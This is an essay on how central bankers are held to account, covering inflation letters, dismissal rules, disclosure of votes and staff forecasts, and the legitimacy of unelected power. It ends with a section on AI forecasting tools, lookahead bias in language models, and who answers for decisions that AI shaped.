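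Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1%, and had written fourteen by early 2012. The government reappointed him in 2008. Andrew Bailey began a new series in September 2021, kept writing through the 11.1% peak, and stayed in office. The letters put a dated prediction of when inflation will return to target on the public record, but chancellors usually reply with support, so the exchange can look like a ritual. The law does not let the government dismiss a governor for missing the target. The grounds for removal are things like long absence, bankruptcy and unfitness for the job.

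Under New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the finance minister and the governor signed a public agreement on the inflation target, and the minister could seek the governor's dismissal for inadequate performance in meeting it. The agreement listed shocks that would excuse a miss, such as natural disasters and changes in indirect taxes. Walsh thought this arrangement matched his theory of contracts for central bankers.

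Inflation, on the measure the Reserve Bank of New Zealand used, slightly exceeded the 2% ceiling in 1995 and again in 1996. The bank's board reviewed the performance of the governor, Don Brash, and did not recommend dismissal. After an election in late 1996, a new coalition raised the ceiling to 3%. This fits McCallum's objection that a government might not enforce a contract that allows it to dismiss the governor for missing the target, although these misses were too small to make dismissal reasonable. In 2022, when inflation passed 7%, the government reappointed the then governor, Adrian Orr. He resigned in 2025 during a dispute over the bank's funding.

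No central bank head in a rich democracy appears to have been dismissed for missing an inflation target. In the nearest cases, something else was also at issue:

- **Australia, 2023.** The government did not extend Philip Lowe's term, though his two predecessors had each received three extra years. Inflation had been far above target, but Lowe was also the public face of the bank's failed guidance on interest rates, and ministers wanted a new governor to carry out the reforms that the outside panel had recommended.
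- **Iceland, 2009.** Parliament rewrote the central bank's law to remove Davíð Oddsson, who had refused to resign. Inflation was above 18% against a target of 2.5%, but the main complaint was the collapse of the country's banks.
- **United States, 2026.** Jerome Powell's term as chairman ended after five years of inflation above target. President Trump's complaint was that Powell had not cut rates sharply, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review as rates remain unchanged* (2026). Lower rates would probably have made the overshoot worse.

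Some of this leniency is reasonable, since much of the 2022 peak in inflation was beyond any central bank's control. It is also hard to hold one person responsible for a committee's decisions. But officials who do not expect to lose their jobs over inflation need other reasons to care about it, such as the professional reputation that Tucker emphasised.

### How public trust changed

Central banks' reputations did suffer. Gallup asks Americans whether they have confidence in the Federal Reserve's chairman to do the right thing for the economy. In 2020, 58% had a great deal or fair amount of confidence in Powell. By 2023 this fell to 36%, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded for any chairman, and it was still below 40% two years later. In the Bank of England's survey, which began in 1999, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied with its work for the first time in 2022. In August 2023,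 dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied people by 21 percentage points.

These figures are a poor measure of how well officials did their jobs. In the 2023 Gallup poll, confidence in President Biden and in his Treasury secretary was about as low as confidence in Powell, so many people may simply have been unhappy with the economy. The British low point came after inflation had fallen well below its peak, but Bank Rate had just reached 5.25% and many households faced much more expensive mortgages. People may have been as angry about higher interest rates as about inflation. A central banker who wanted to be popular in 2023 would have had a reason to cut rates too early.

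### What hearings, votes and minutes reveal

Legislators question central bankers regularly. The Federal Reserve's chairman testifies to both houses of Congress twice a year, the president of the European Central Bank appears before a committee of the European Parliament every quarter, and members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee go before the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons. None of these bodies can order a change in interest rates or dismiss an official for a poor answer. Aikman complained that British MPs hardly ever asked how the Bank made its forecasts, which suggests that their hearings left a lot unexamined.

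The American hearings are based on a 1978 law that requires a report twice a year on monetary policy and "prospects for the future". TrendMacro, an investment research firm, takes this to mean that the Federal Reserve cannot abolish forward guidance entirely. That reading seems too strong, because officials can discuss the economic outlook without saying where they will set rates.

Legislators can question central bankers about their published votes and minutes. The June 2026 meeting shows how much people's impression of a meeting depends on which record they look at.

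| Record of the June 2026 meeting | When the public sees it | What it contains | Names attached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Same day | 12–0 to leave the rate unchanged | Yes |
| Rate projections | Same day | 9 officials expected a higher rate by year-end, 8 the same rate and 1 a lower rate | No |
| Minutes | Three weeks later | A few officials saw a case for raising the rate at once | No |
| Transcript and full staff forecast | After about five years | Who said what, and the staff's figures | Yes |

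The Fed committee's projections showed an even split that was not visible in its vote. The minutes, which Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) covered on 8 July, gave some of the reasons, but they described the two camps as "many participants" and "many other participants", which is too vague to hold anyone responsible. The split became easier to see at the next meeting, when Warsh announced a vote of 9 to 3.

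Publishing votes by name lets the public judge each official, but it also lets a president identify which officials to push out. The European Central Bank does not publish how its members voted, partly so that governments cannot punish their own country's governor for an unwelcome vote.

### The five-year wait for staff forecasts

The Federal Reserve's staff forecast would be the most useful record for judging its decisions, but the Federal Reserve releases it last. Until then, the public has only a summary in the minutes, without the forecast's full quarterly figures. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve disclosed that its staff had raised their inflation forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and lowered their growth forecast "a bit". The only figure it gave for future inflation was about 2% in 2028, so outsiders cannot calculate a forecast error from the summary.

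A chairman's term lasts four years, but the forecasts are released after about five. The public will not see the forecasts Kevin Warsh received at his first meetings until after his current term ends in 2030, and Congress will have to decide whether to confirm him for a second term without seeing them. The forecasts from 2021, when officials were calling inflation transitory, should come out around the start of 2027, after Powell has left the chairmanship.

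Robert Hetzel, a former official of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, wants the Federal Reserve to publish its staff forecasts and meeting transcripts sooner to make officials more accountable (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, October 2026).

The usual defence of the delay is that people speak more freely in private. Some evidence for this comes from transcripts. In 1993 members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned that tapes of their past meetings had survived as transcripts, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. The economists Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared the discussions before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared and cited more data, but they also became less willing to challenge the others. The economists judged that the gains probably outweighed the losses.

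That finding concerns debate among people, not tables of forecasts. The Bank of England publishes its forecast on the day of the decision, so early publication is workable. The Federal Reserve's staff might shade their figures if investors would read them within hours, but they would have less reason to if publication were delayed by a year, because markets would have moved on. A one-year delay would still let Congress compare the staff's forecasts with the outcome while the officials who had relied on them were in office. Hetzel's case therefore looks stronger for the staff forecasts than for the transcripts.

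### Warsh's case for publishing less

Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has published a quarterly chart that uses anonymous dots to show each official's expected path for the policy rate. On 17 June 2026, at his first meeting as chairman, Warsh submitted no dot. The committee also cut its statement to a few short paragraphs and removed the forward guidance. *The Straits Times* compared the result to the brief announcements of Alan Greenspan's time as chairman, which ended in 2006.

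Warsh's main argument is that officials who publish a path for interest rates feel tied to it after the facts have changed. Steil agrees, arguing that they have an incentive to vote for the rates they forecast even when newer data have discredited the forecast. Australia's experience partly supports this, because the central bank's pandemic guidance made it embarrassing to raise the rate in 2022, but the bank still raised it.

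The American projections of 2026 are weaker evidence for his view. In March, officials were discussing how long to wait before cutting rates. By June, half of those who submitted projections expected to raise rates, and six of those nine expected more than one rise, as Saphir reported. Officials had changed their published rate paths within three months. Warsh himself told reporters that his colleagues had filled in their projections with "the big erasers" and did not feel bound by them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026).

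Warsh also argued at the same press conference that publishing a rate path can keep central banks from learning what markets think. Suppose investors think that inflation is rising and that the policy rate will need to reach 5%, but officials have published a path that stops at 4%. Investors who expect the officials to follow that path will trade as if the rate will be 4%. The officials then see 4% in market prices and take it as confirmation of their own view. Warsh said this leaves central bankers "blind" to their most important source of information.

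Silence only partly solves this problem. Bond prices still depend on what investors expect the central bank to do. Without guidance, investors have to guess, and their guesses about what officials will do get mixed up with their views of the economy. Stock prices fell and short-term bond yields jumped after the June announcement, possibly in reaction to the new silence or to the nine officials who expected higher rates.

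Warsh wants the public to judge the Federal Reserve by whether it delivers stable prices. He accepted more responsibility than many central bankers do, saying that inflation is "a choice", and he kept the 2% target out of the review until the Federal Reserve has shown it can meet that target. He deserves credit for this, because loosening a target after missing it is an easy way to escape blame. But results take years and depend partly on luck, so the public also needs officials to explain their decisions along the way. When a reporter asked why the committee had not raised rates, given its worries about inflation, Warsh replied that he had nothing to add to the statement. He also gave the committee a single proposal instead of the usual several alternatives, so future readers of the record will know less about what officials considered and rejected.

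### The case for publishing more

Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argued in October that explaining the reaction function is different from giving forward guidance, according to a news report in Central Banking (*Hammack*, 2026). Forward guidance, such as "We expect to raise the rate to 4% by December," can go out of date overnight. A reaction function describes how officials would change interest rates in response to economic news, as in "If inflation is still above 3% in December and unemployment has not risen, we will probably raise the rate." This allows for new information, so Warsh's objection about being tied to old views mostly does not apply. Outsiders can also check in December whether officials did what they described.

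But a committee of 19 people does not have one reaction function. *Warsh's communications dilemma*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, accepts that the current framework is imperfect but concludes that the remedy is to make the reaction function clearer, so that Congress and the public can enforce the legal mandate. The same blog's *The Fed's five task forces* proposes publishing each official's rate path, by name, next to that person's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth.

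For example, two officials might both expect a policy rate of 4% at the end of next year, but one expects inflation of 2% by then and the other expects 3%. Today's chart would show identical dots for them. The fuller table would show that the first official believes 4% is enough to restore stable prices, while the second is willing to live with above-target inflation for longer. If the rate ends up at 4% and inflation at 3%, the second official understood the economy better, though Congress might still prefer the first one's priorities.

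This would also ease the problem that each official's projections assume a different policy. Outsiders could give the most weight to forecasts from officials whose preferred interest rate turned out to be close to the actual one.

The proposal to attach names to the forecasts is harder to judge. Without names, nobody can tell which officials have been right over the years, but according to the blog, the committee would probably resist this change the most. Officials might copy one another to avoid standing out, as some did once they knew about the transcripts. A president looking for an official to replace could also see who intended to keep rates high. Publishing the linked forecasts without names at first, then adding the names after a year or two, would keep much of the benefit.

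A review of the Federal Reserve's communications will settle some of these questions. Warsh appointed five task forces, including one on communications, and said he hoped that most, if not all, would conclude by the end of 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026), three people lead the communications task force: Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, who wrote the open letters discussed earlier. Warsh has said that the review will cover press conferences, minutes and transcripts as well as the dots, so it could expand or reduce the public record. The committee will make the final decisions.

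The old system continues in the meantime, and the Federal Reserve (2026) published officials' projections again in September. The task force on productivity and jobs held a conference in November (Warsh, 2026), but the communications task force does not appear to have published any recommendations by early December.

### Who can dismiss an American central banker

While the Federal Reserve was reconsidering what to publish, the Supreme Court was deciding how easily a president could remove the Federal Reserve's officials. Its governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause", a phrase it doesn't define. Officials at many other American agencies had similar protection under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision.

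On 29 June 2026 the court overturned that decision in a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired without giving a cause. The six conservative justices held that the Constitution does not allow Congress to protect the heads of such agencies from removal (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). They made an exception for the Federal Reserve. The court had hinted at this in 2025, when it described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured body with roots in the country's first national banks.

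In a separate ruling the same day, the court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she challenges her dismissal. Trump had tried to fire her over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denies them and says the real reason was her refusal to give in to pressure over interest rates. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removing her without notice or any check by a court would reduce her protection to "little more than at-will employment".

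The ruling protects Cook's right to a fair procedure more than her job. Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing prevents Trump from "trying again" if he gives her proper notice and a chance to respond, and Trump promised to act immediately. Her victory at this stage also doesn't settle how serious an allegation must be to count as cause. The vote was so close that one more justice on the other side would have let a president remove a governor first and argue about it afterwards. The governor's absence during that dispute might last long enough to change several interest rate decisions.

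In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authorities barred the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties over bribery allegations. The European Union's Court of Justice overturned the ban the following year because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of serious misconduct, but it did not decide whether he was guilty. The court's power to ask for evidence makes it harder for a government to use an accusation as a pretext for removing a governor, and the court does not belong to any single member state.

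### Penalising poor results without penalising unwelcome decisions

Misconduct rules provide no way to dismiss a central banker who is honest but bad at the job. A rule that ties dismissal to inflation would provide one, but a simple version would mostly punish central bankers for bad luck.

Suppose a competent central banker keeps inflation on target on average, but shocks that are unrelated from year to year push annual inflation away from the target with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the law required dismissal after any year in which inflation was more than 1 point off target, the banker would have an 85% chance of dismissal within five years. If the law applied the same limit to the five-year average instead, the chance would be about 2.5%, because the shocks would largely cancel out. The five-year test would still catch 99% of bankers who let inflation run 2 points too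 high on average.

Real shocks do not always cancel out. British inflation averaged more than 5% from 2021 to 2024, so the five-year rule would probably have removed the governor, although much of that inflation came from energy prices. Somebody therefore has to judge how much of a miss to excuse. New Zealand used a list of acceptable shocks. Another method is to compare a country with others that faced the same shock, which would have excused most central banks in 2022.

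A larger difficulty is that a government can dismiss an official for one reason and choose the replacement for another. If the law had allowed dismissal for poor results in early 2026, Trump could lawfully have removed Powell and appointed someone who would let inflation rise further. Binder found that political pressure is nearly always for easier policy, which suggests that this danger is not limited to one president.

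Several safeguards would make that harder. The government could be allowed to act only if an independent body found that the central bank had failed. The law could limit the evidence to decisions at least two years old, since interest rates take about that long to have their full effect. It would then be difficult to threaten an official over the next vote. A deputy could serve until the legislature approved a successor by a large majority, so that the government gained little from creating a vacancy. Courts could check that the government had followed the procedure, as the Supreme Court did for Cook.

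Governments can also use appointments to hold central bankers to account. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, so politicians cannot sway their decisions with the prospect of another, but poor performance goes unpunished. Where terms are renewable, a government can penalize an official by not reappointing him, as happened to Lowe, which is much less disruptive than dismissal. But renewable terms give officials a reason to please the government as their terms near an end. Renewal would be safer if the government had to publish its reasons and an independent assessment of the official's record. That assessment would have to use the forecasts the official saw at the time, which in the United States are still secret when a Federal Reserve chairman's four-year term ends.

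## Whether a good record justifies unelected power

Rules on dismissal deal with central bankers who do badly. Doing well does not settle whether they should hold the power at all, although defenders of independence often argue as if it did. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal of low and stable inflation.
2. Independent experts reach that goal better than politicians do.
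3. The public can check whether the experts have reached it.
4. Delegating interest rates to them is therefore legitimate, meaning that citizens have good reason to accept even the decisions they dislike.

### How far agreement on the goal goes

Few voters want high inflation, but they agree less about what to sacrifice to avoid it. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. Its governor, Mark Carney, said that preventing this would have raised unemployment by 250,000, and the Bank's policy committee accepted the inflation. Germany's Bundesbank made the opposite choice after reunification, and a deep recession followed. In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, the philosopher Jens van 't Klooster uses both cases to argue that central bankers make political choices even when nobody disputes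 the goal.

Economists answer that if higher inflation creates no lasting jobs, as the theory of inflation bias holds, a country gives up nothing lasting by choosing low inflation, and politicians can safely hand over the task. That is a good reason to have a low target, but it doesn't settle how fast to bring inflation back to the target, because the 250,000 people in Carney's estimate would have lost their jobs in the short run.

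### Why expertise is not enough

Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) calls expertise "necessary but not sufficient" for giving officials independence. A government that lacks expertise can keep the decision and have experts advise it in public. Delegation improves on this only where politicians would be tempted to ignore good advice, so the second step of the argument depends on the commitment problem. This fits the forecasting evidence, in which central banks had little lasting advantage over private economists.

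But politicians face similar temptations in almost every area of policy. Lastra quotes the economist Gerald Holtham, who asked in 1993 why nobody proposed taking taxes and public spending out of politics too, since there was more international evidence of governments manipulating those to win elections. A panel of economists might well run a pension system more prudently than a parliament does. If better results were enough to justify delegation, voters would have very little left to decide.

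Experts also have their own leanings. Van 't Klooster cites Christopher Adolph's study of 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, in which 47% of board members had never worked outside finance or government. Those from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. The members from finance may have been right, but their preferences seem to have come partly from their careers.

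### Tucker's conditions

Tucker accepts that most of government has trouble keeping its promises, so he adds conditions that limit how far delegation can spread. The main ones are:

- The legislature can state a clear goal, after public debate, and monitor whether the agency meets it. An inflation rate of 2% qualifies. The American broadcasting regulator's duty to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity" does not.
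- The public's preferences about the goal are broadly settled.
- Elected politicians cannot credibly commit to the goal themselves.
- The officials make no big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values. This rules out delegating taxes and social security.

A clear goal also makes appointments less important, because a president does not change policy by appointing a new official. Tucker contrasts this with commercial bank supervision, which he calls a "trust us" regime. Supervisors say they cannot publish the condition of each bank, so legislators learn that supervision was poor only after a bank fails.

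Interest rate policy meets the third condition best and the fourth worst. It meets the first only in part, because a goal with a numerical target can crowd out one without. Morris (2025) points out in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* that Australian law ranked full employment equally with stable prices, but the Reserve Bank of Australia's 2021 annual report measured its performance on both only by the inflation target.

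Tucker's full list of conditions is much longer. In a review of *Unelected Power*, Van 't Klooster counts between 17 and more than 40, and doubts that failing any one of them could make an agency illegitimate. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) reports that Tucker admits legislatures almost never specify goals clearly enough, and that he does not want to forbid delegation wherever it falls short. His conditions therefore work better as a way to find faults to repair than as a pass-or-fail test for agencies.

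### Why good results are not enough

All public policy fails occasionally, and Tucker argues that legitimacy holds an institution together when it does. Voters who are angry with a government can remove it without losing faith in democracy. They can't vote out central bankers, so their anger may turn against the system itself. A central bank that justified its power only by its results would also lose that justification in its first bad year, when politicians would be most tempted to take over.

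Good results also cannot make up for a lack of authority. Suppose a central bank hits its inflation target every year but decides for itself which industries receive cheap loans. Its inflation record would be perfect, but it would have done much of its work without approval from any elected official.

Tucker argues for independence on constitutional grounds. A government that controls money can shrink its debts through surprise inflation, which is in effect a tax that the legislature never approved. He concludes that elected presidents and prime ministers are the last people who should control money. Morris asks why it is any more acceptable for unelected officials to hold this power. The usual reply is that central bankers gain nothing by using it to win votes. That is fair, but it justifies giving the power only to officials who keep to a goal the legislature has set.

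### Delegation as a tool of elected governments

Van 't Klooster reaches a similar conclusion without Tucker's ban on political choices. He rejects the principle that elected governments must always be able to reverse experts' decisions. He attributes this principle to the economist Paul Samuelson, who told Congress in 1964 that American democracy had no place for a central bank answerable only to itself. Van 't Klooster objects that it would also rule out independent competition authorities and environmental commissions. His decisive objection is that it would stop voters who want an independent central bank from choosing one.

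He would let elected governments decide, provided they can justify the decision to citizens. They have to weigh the policies they give up against the expected improvement in monetary policy. A government that only wants stable prices gives up little, but one that wants to use low interest rates to finance public investment gives up much more and needs a better reason.

Van 't Klooster thinks the balance changed after the financial crisis of 2008. Until then, central banks mostly set short-term interest rates. The European Central Bank (ECB) then bought €185 billion of bonds from five troubled euro area governments and sent letters to heads of state about labour market reform. Later it bought company bonds, including those of oil and gas firms, car makers and the airline Ryanair. Its legal mandate hardly changed. Tools that can favour a particular country or company are worth more to a government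 than control of one interest rate, and central bankers have no special training in using them fairly.

He suggests mandates that cover more goals and explain how to weigh them, a bigger role for governments in choosing tools and settling conflicts between goals, and central bankers with more varied expertise. Tucker would instead narrow the powers to fit the mandate. He prefers a single goal, or a clear ranking if there are several, according to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. Tucker's approach makes the record easier to check, since a bank with five goals can nearly always point to one that it met. But the next crisis may require a tool that the legislature has not authorised.

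### The Australian override

Australia's government has kept the power to overrule its central bank since 1959. If the treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree, the treasurer can ask the cabinet to impose a policy. The government must then accept responsibility for the policy and give Parliament its reasons along with a statement from the bank. No government has ever used this power. The 2023 review of the bank recommended abolishing it because a future government might undermine the bank's independence by using it or threatening to. Labor and the conservative opposition both supported this at first, but the opposition changed its mind as living costs stayed high and an election approached, and the power survived.

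Morris thinks Parliament was right to keep it. Higher interest rates move money from borrowers to banks, and when they raise unemployment and hold down wages, from workers to owners of capital. She concludes that central banks fail Tucker's condition about gains and losses. But the condition allows policy to have such effects as long as the mandate tells officials how to choose between them, which mandates rarely do. Inflation also creates winners and losers, so officials who leave rates alone are making a choice as well.

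This is a strong argument that interest rates are political, but a weaker one that an override would help the people who lose from high rates. Paul Keating, as treasurer in the late 1980s, threatened to use the override to make the central bank raise rates faster. In 1982 John Howard raised the possibility of using it when he wanted the central bank to release funds that banks could lend only to home buyers. The departing governor warned of "civil war", but the central bank eventually gave in. An election was due within about a year, so Howard's request looks much like the political pressure that independence is meant to prevent.

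Morris values such threats because they make the two sides talk. But the law requires public statements only when a government formally overrules the bank, so a threat can change policy without any. The override is still better than the secret pressure Richard Nixon put on the Federal Reserve, because a bank that refuses to give in can force the government to act openly.

Morris also proposes making the bank's choices less painful. She draws on John Maynard Keynes's 1940 suggestion that governments make households save. People would have less to spend while inflation was high, as they do when interest rates rise, but would keep the money instead of paying it to lenders.

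### What the inflation record leaves out of bond buying

Bond buying is the hardest case for judging a central bank by its inflation record. Central banks turned to this policy, known as quantitative easing, when short-term rates were already near zero. A central bank creates money and uses it to buy bonds, mostly from private investors. The extra demand raises bond prices and lowers long-term interest rates. It also raises the prices of other assets, which makes their owners richer. At its height, the Bank of England's programme equalled about 40% of Britain's annual output.

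Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, cites an estimate by Bank of England economists that the policy raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by about £3,000 each and that of the richest tenth by £350,000. The difference is so large partly because the rich had far more to begin with. If one household has £20,000 and another has £2 million, a 15% rise in asset prices gives them £3,000 and £300,000. The gap in pounds widens, but the second household is still a hundred times as rich as the first. The Bank's economists found broadly similar effects in percentage terms. Poorer households also gained if the policy saved their jobs.

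Voters disagree about whether that was fair, and they cannot settle it by looking at the inflation record. Suppose inflation is 1% and a central bank could bring it back to 2% by buying government bonds, buying the bonds of large companies or sending every citizen a cheque. All three would meet the target equally well, but they would benefit different people.

Other checks do not address the question either. The European Union's Court of Justice upheld two ECB bond-buying programmes, but it reviews whether the bank stayed within its mandate and leaves the content of the decision to the bank. American courts have declined to review monetary policy since 1929, according to Lastra. A House of Lords committee examined the wider effects in 2021 and raised concerns about inequality and the risk to public finances. By then the Bank of England had been buying bonds for twelve years, and such programmes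 are harder to reverse than to start.

Tucker defends the decision to leave this stimulus to central banks. Low interest rates hurt savers, who vote in large numbers, so politicians would have found it hard to provide enough support after 2008. Investors might also have suspected them of planning to inflate away the government's debt. But he wants legislatures to settle in advance any major effects on who gains and who loses, and central banks to consult elected politicians before using their powers in unforeseen ways. He thinks the ECB should have consulted them. Britain came closer to what he wants, because the Treasury agreed to cover the Bank of England's losses on the bonds.

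Without such an agreement, nobody has to answer for the results. Van 't Klooster notes that central bankers say governments forced them into bond buying by spending too little, while politicians blame central banks for its side effects.

### When to take the power back

None of these writers gives a number for how bad a record would have to be to justify changing or withdrawing delegated powers. Tucker leaves the decision to legislatures, whose main job in overseeing an independent agency is to decide whether to keep, change or repeal its powers. Morris cites Leah Downey's proposal that governments regularly review the powers they have delegated, and a suggestion by the scholar Pinnow that governments be able to declare an economic emergency and temporarily run monetary policy themselves. Van 't Klooster says in his 2025 chapter that the arrangement will need revising if central bankers turn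 out not to be especially well placed to handle this century's main economic problems.

In 2017 Lawrence Summers told Tucker that central bank independence possibly "can no longer be justified in its current form". He argued that with inflation too low, the old fear that politicians would create too much of it had lost its force, and that central banks' work now overlapped more with government spending and lending. Neither argument was a complaint about poor performance. The first has held up poorly, since inflation was at its highest in decades five years later, but the second still holds.

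Even a terrible record may be hard to blame on a central bank. Milton Friedman read every Federal Reserve annual report from 1913 to the early 1960s. He noticed that the reports described monetary policy as extremely powerful in good years and as only one tool among many in depressions.

The right response also depends on what went wrong. If officials ignored clear evidence, a government can replace them and leave the institution alone. If the target was wrong, the legislature can change it. If bond buying made the rich richer in a way voters reject, the legislature can require approval for it and still let the bank set interest rates. Ending independence makes sense only if it no longer produces better results than political control would. Independent central banks did no better than others in the 2022 inflation surge. Several decades of such results would be a serious case against independence,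 but one surge is not, especially when political control under Turkey's president was producing much worse results at the time.

Legislatures also need to be able to act on their verdict. Pinnow argues that the law should protect a central bank only as much as is needed for people to believe in the inflation target. The ECB's treaty probably protects it more than that.

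## What the precedent offers for delegating authority to AI

Central bank staff already use AI to prepare forecasts, but people still set interest rates. In 2024 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, urged central banks to use AI to improve their inflation forecasts but said it should not replace humans in setting rates, according to BusinessLIVE's *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (2024).

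### AI in central bank forecasting

The ECB has used a machine-learning model to help prepare its rate decisions since late 2022. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a quantile regression forest. It groups past periods with similar conditions, using 60 measures such as wage growth and the prices firms expect to charge, and repeats this many times in slightly different ways. It then uses the inflation that followed the periods most like the present. The average of those outcomes is the forecast, and their spread gives a range.

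ECB staff compare the model's range with the official projection. If the projection lies near the bottom of the range, inflation may well turn out higher than projected. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the range for inflation excluding food and energy lay above the projection, and the outcome was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. When the model gave no strong warning, the projections were closer. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four quarters, and some of the economists reporting them helped to develop the model. The forecasts also looked only a few months ahead, where central banks already had their clearest lead over rivals.

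*Deep-π* (2026) tests a neural network on the inflation surge by comparing its year-ahead forecasts with those of American professional forecasters in twelve quarterly surveys from 2021 to 2023. The network's forecasts were much closer to actual inflation while it was rising, but the professionals were better at anticipating the fall. The network's designers already knew about the surge, however, and used revised data that nobody had at the time.

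Forecasting figures before they are published is a fairer test. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models search the web and estimate 16 American economic figures every hour until their official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The main score gives more weight to figures that usually move share prices, and a score of zero matches the median of the economists Bloomberg surveys. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 0.004, effectively a tie. The AI models tended to do better than the economists on production and housing, and worse on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

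Companies have since released stronger models, so the tie probably understates what AI can do now. But the test covered the latest month or quarter, and a rate-setter needs to know about inflation a year or two ahead.

### Years the model has already seen

Researchers would like to test AI on decades of past forecasts instead of waiting for new outcomes. But a language model asked in 2026 to forecast 2022 inflation, as if it were still 2021, has trained on text describing what happened.

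Telling a model to ignore later events does not seem to work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One version of the prompt might give the date as May 2005 and forbid knowledge from after May 2002. Another gave the same figures but dated them February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should make much the same forecasts in both cases.

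The two economists, who work at Russia's central bank, repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. For 2010–12, when interest rates stayed close to zero, requests with the true date nearly always produced forecasts near zero, while those with the fake date often produced higher ones. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model might react to the year 2030 for some other reason, but their results are a good reason to distrust a model's accuracy on years it saw in training.

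Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found the same problem in company data. They estimated how likely a model was to have learned each outcome in training, a likelihood that was well above zero for the training period and fell almost to zero right after it. The model's forecasts of share returns and company investment were most accurate for the outcomes it was most likely to have learned.

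This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), AI agents played the members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, debated and voted. Their decisions matched 93.75% of the committee's real ones in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 out of 16 meetings. If the underlying models had trained on news from those years, some of the matches may reflect memory rather than prediction. A system that imitated the committee perfectly would also have waited until March 2022 to raise rates.

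The only safe test is to forecast now and wait. A two-year forecast made in December 2026 will come due in December 2028.

### Who answers for a forecast that AI shaped

Suppose a model predicts higher inflation, the staff raise their forecast by 0.3 points, and the committee postpones a rate cut. Inflation then falls and unemployment rises. The committee voted for the delay, but its members may not know how much of the forecast came from the model or why the model predicted higher inflation.

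Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that having humans take the final decision is not enough, because AI can influence that decision by changing which risks officials consider. She argues that human oversight is meaningful only if people can understand, question and reject the AI's output. She wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. She does not ask for every model to be public.

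Her proposal requires few resources and fills a gap, because central bank forecasts already combine models with staff judgement, and outsiders cannot separate the two. A log would also let reviewers compare the model's output with the staff's final forecast. If the staff's changes usually made the forecast worse, they should defer more to the model. If the staff never changed anything, their review may have become a formality.

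### Binding money to a program

Economists proposed replacing central bankers' judgement with a formula long before modern AI. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, thought that rule "extremely undesirable" and preferred one that responds to the economy. His best-known version sets the interest rate like this:

policy rate = 2 + inflation + ½ (inflation − 2) + ½ (output gap)

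The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 4% and output at normal, the formula sets the interest rate at 7%. Applied mechanically to Britain's 11.1% inflation in October 2022, again with output at normal, it gives 17.7%. The Bank of England raised its rate no higher than 5.25%, and inflation still came down. Taylor accepts that policy should adapt to some shocks, but each exception requires the kind of judgement that the rule was meant to remove.

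In *Digital Delegation Doctrine*, Solowey (2019) suggests that Congress could write such rules as computer code. Citizens would hold digital money in accounts at the central bank. When inflation or another measure crossed a threshold, the code would change the interest rate on the accounts or pay money into them. American law lets Congress delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle", and Solowey argues that a well-defined algorithm meets that standard better than ordinary legal language does. It would also matter less who appoints and dismisses the officials.

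He concedes that the problem of trust would shrink but not disappear, because somebody still has to turn the policy into code and could do it wrongly. McCallum's objection to contracts for central bankers also applies, because a government that wants to win an election can rewrite the program. Code would restrain politicians only if changing it were slow and public.

A modern AI system with a mandate written in ordinary language would have a great deal of discretion, unlike a machine that runs a formula, which has almost none.

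### Which tasks suit a machine

*When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics, places tasks on a scale by how well they suit AI. AI should do better and more cheaply than people at tasks with clear goals, fixed rules and many repetitions, such as running payment systems or enforcing routine banking rules. It is least suited to financial crises and sudden inflation, which a central banker may face once in a career. These provide little data to train on, and officials may have to work out their goals as they go. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) makes the same division between routine supervision and the stability of the whole financial system.

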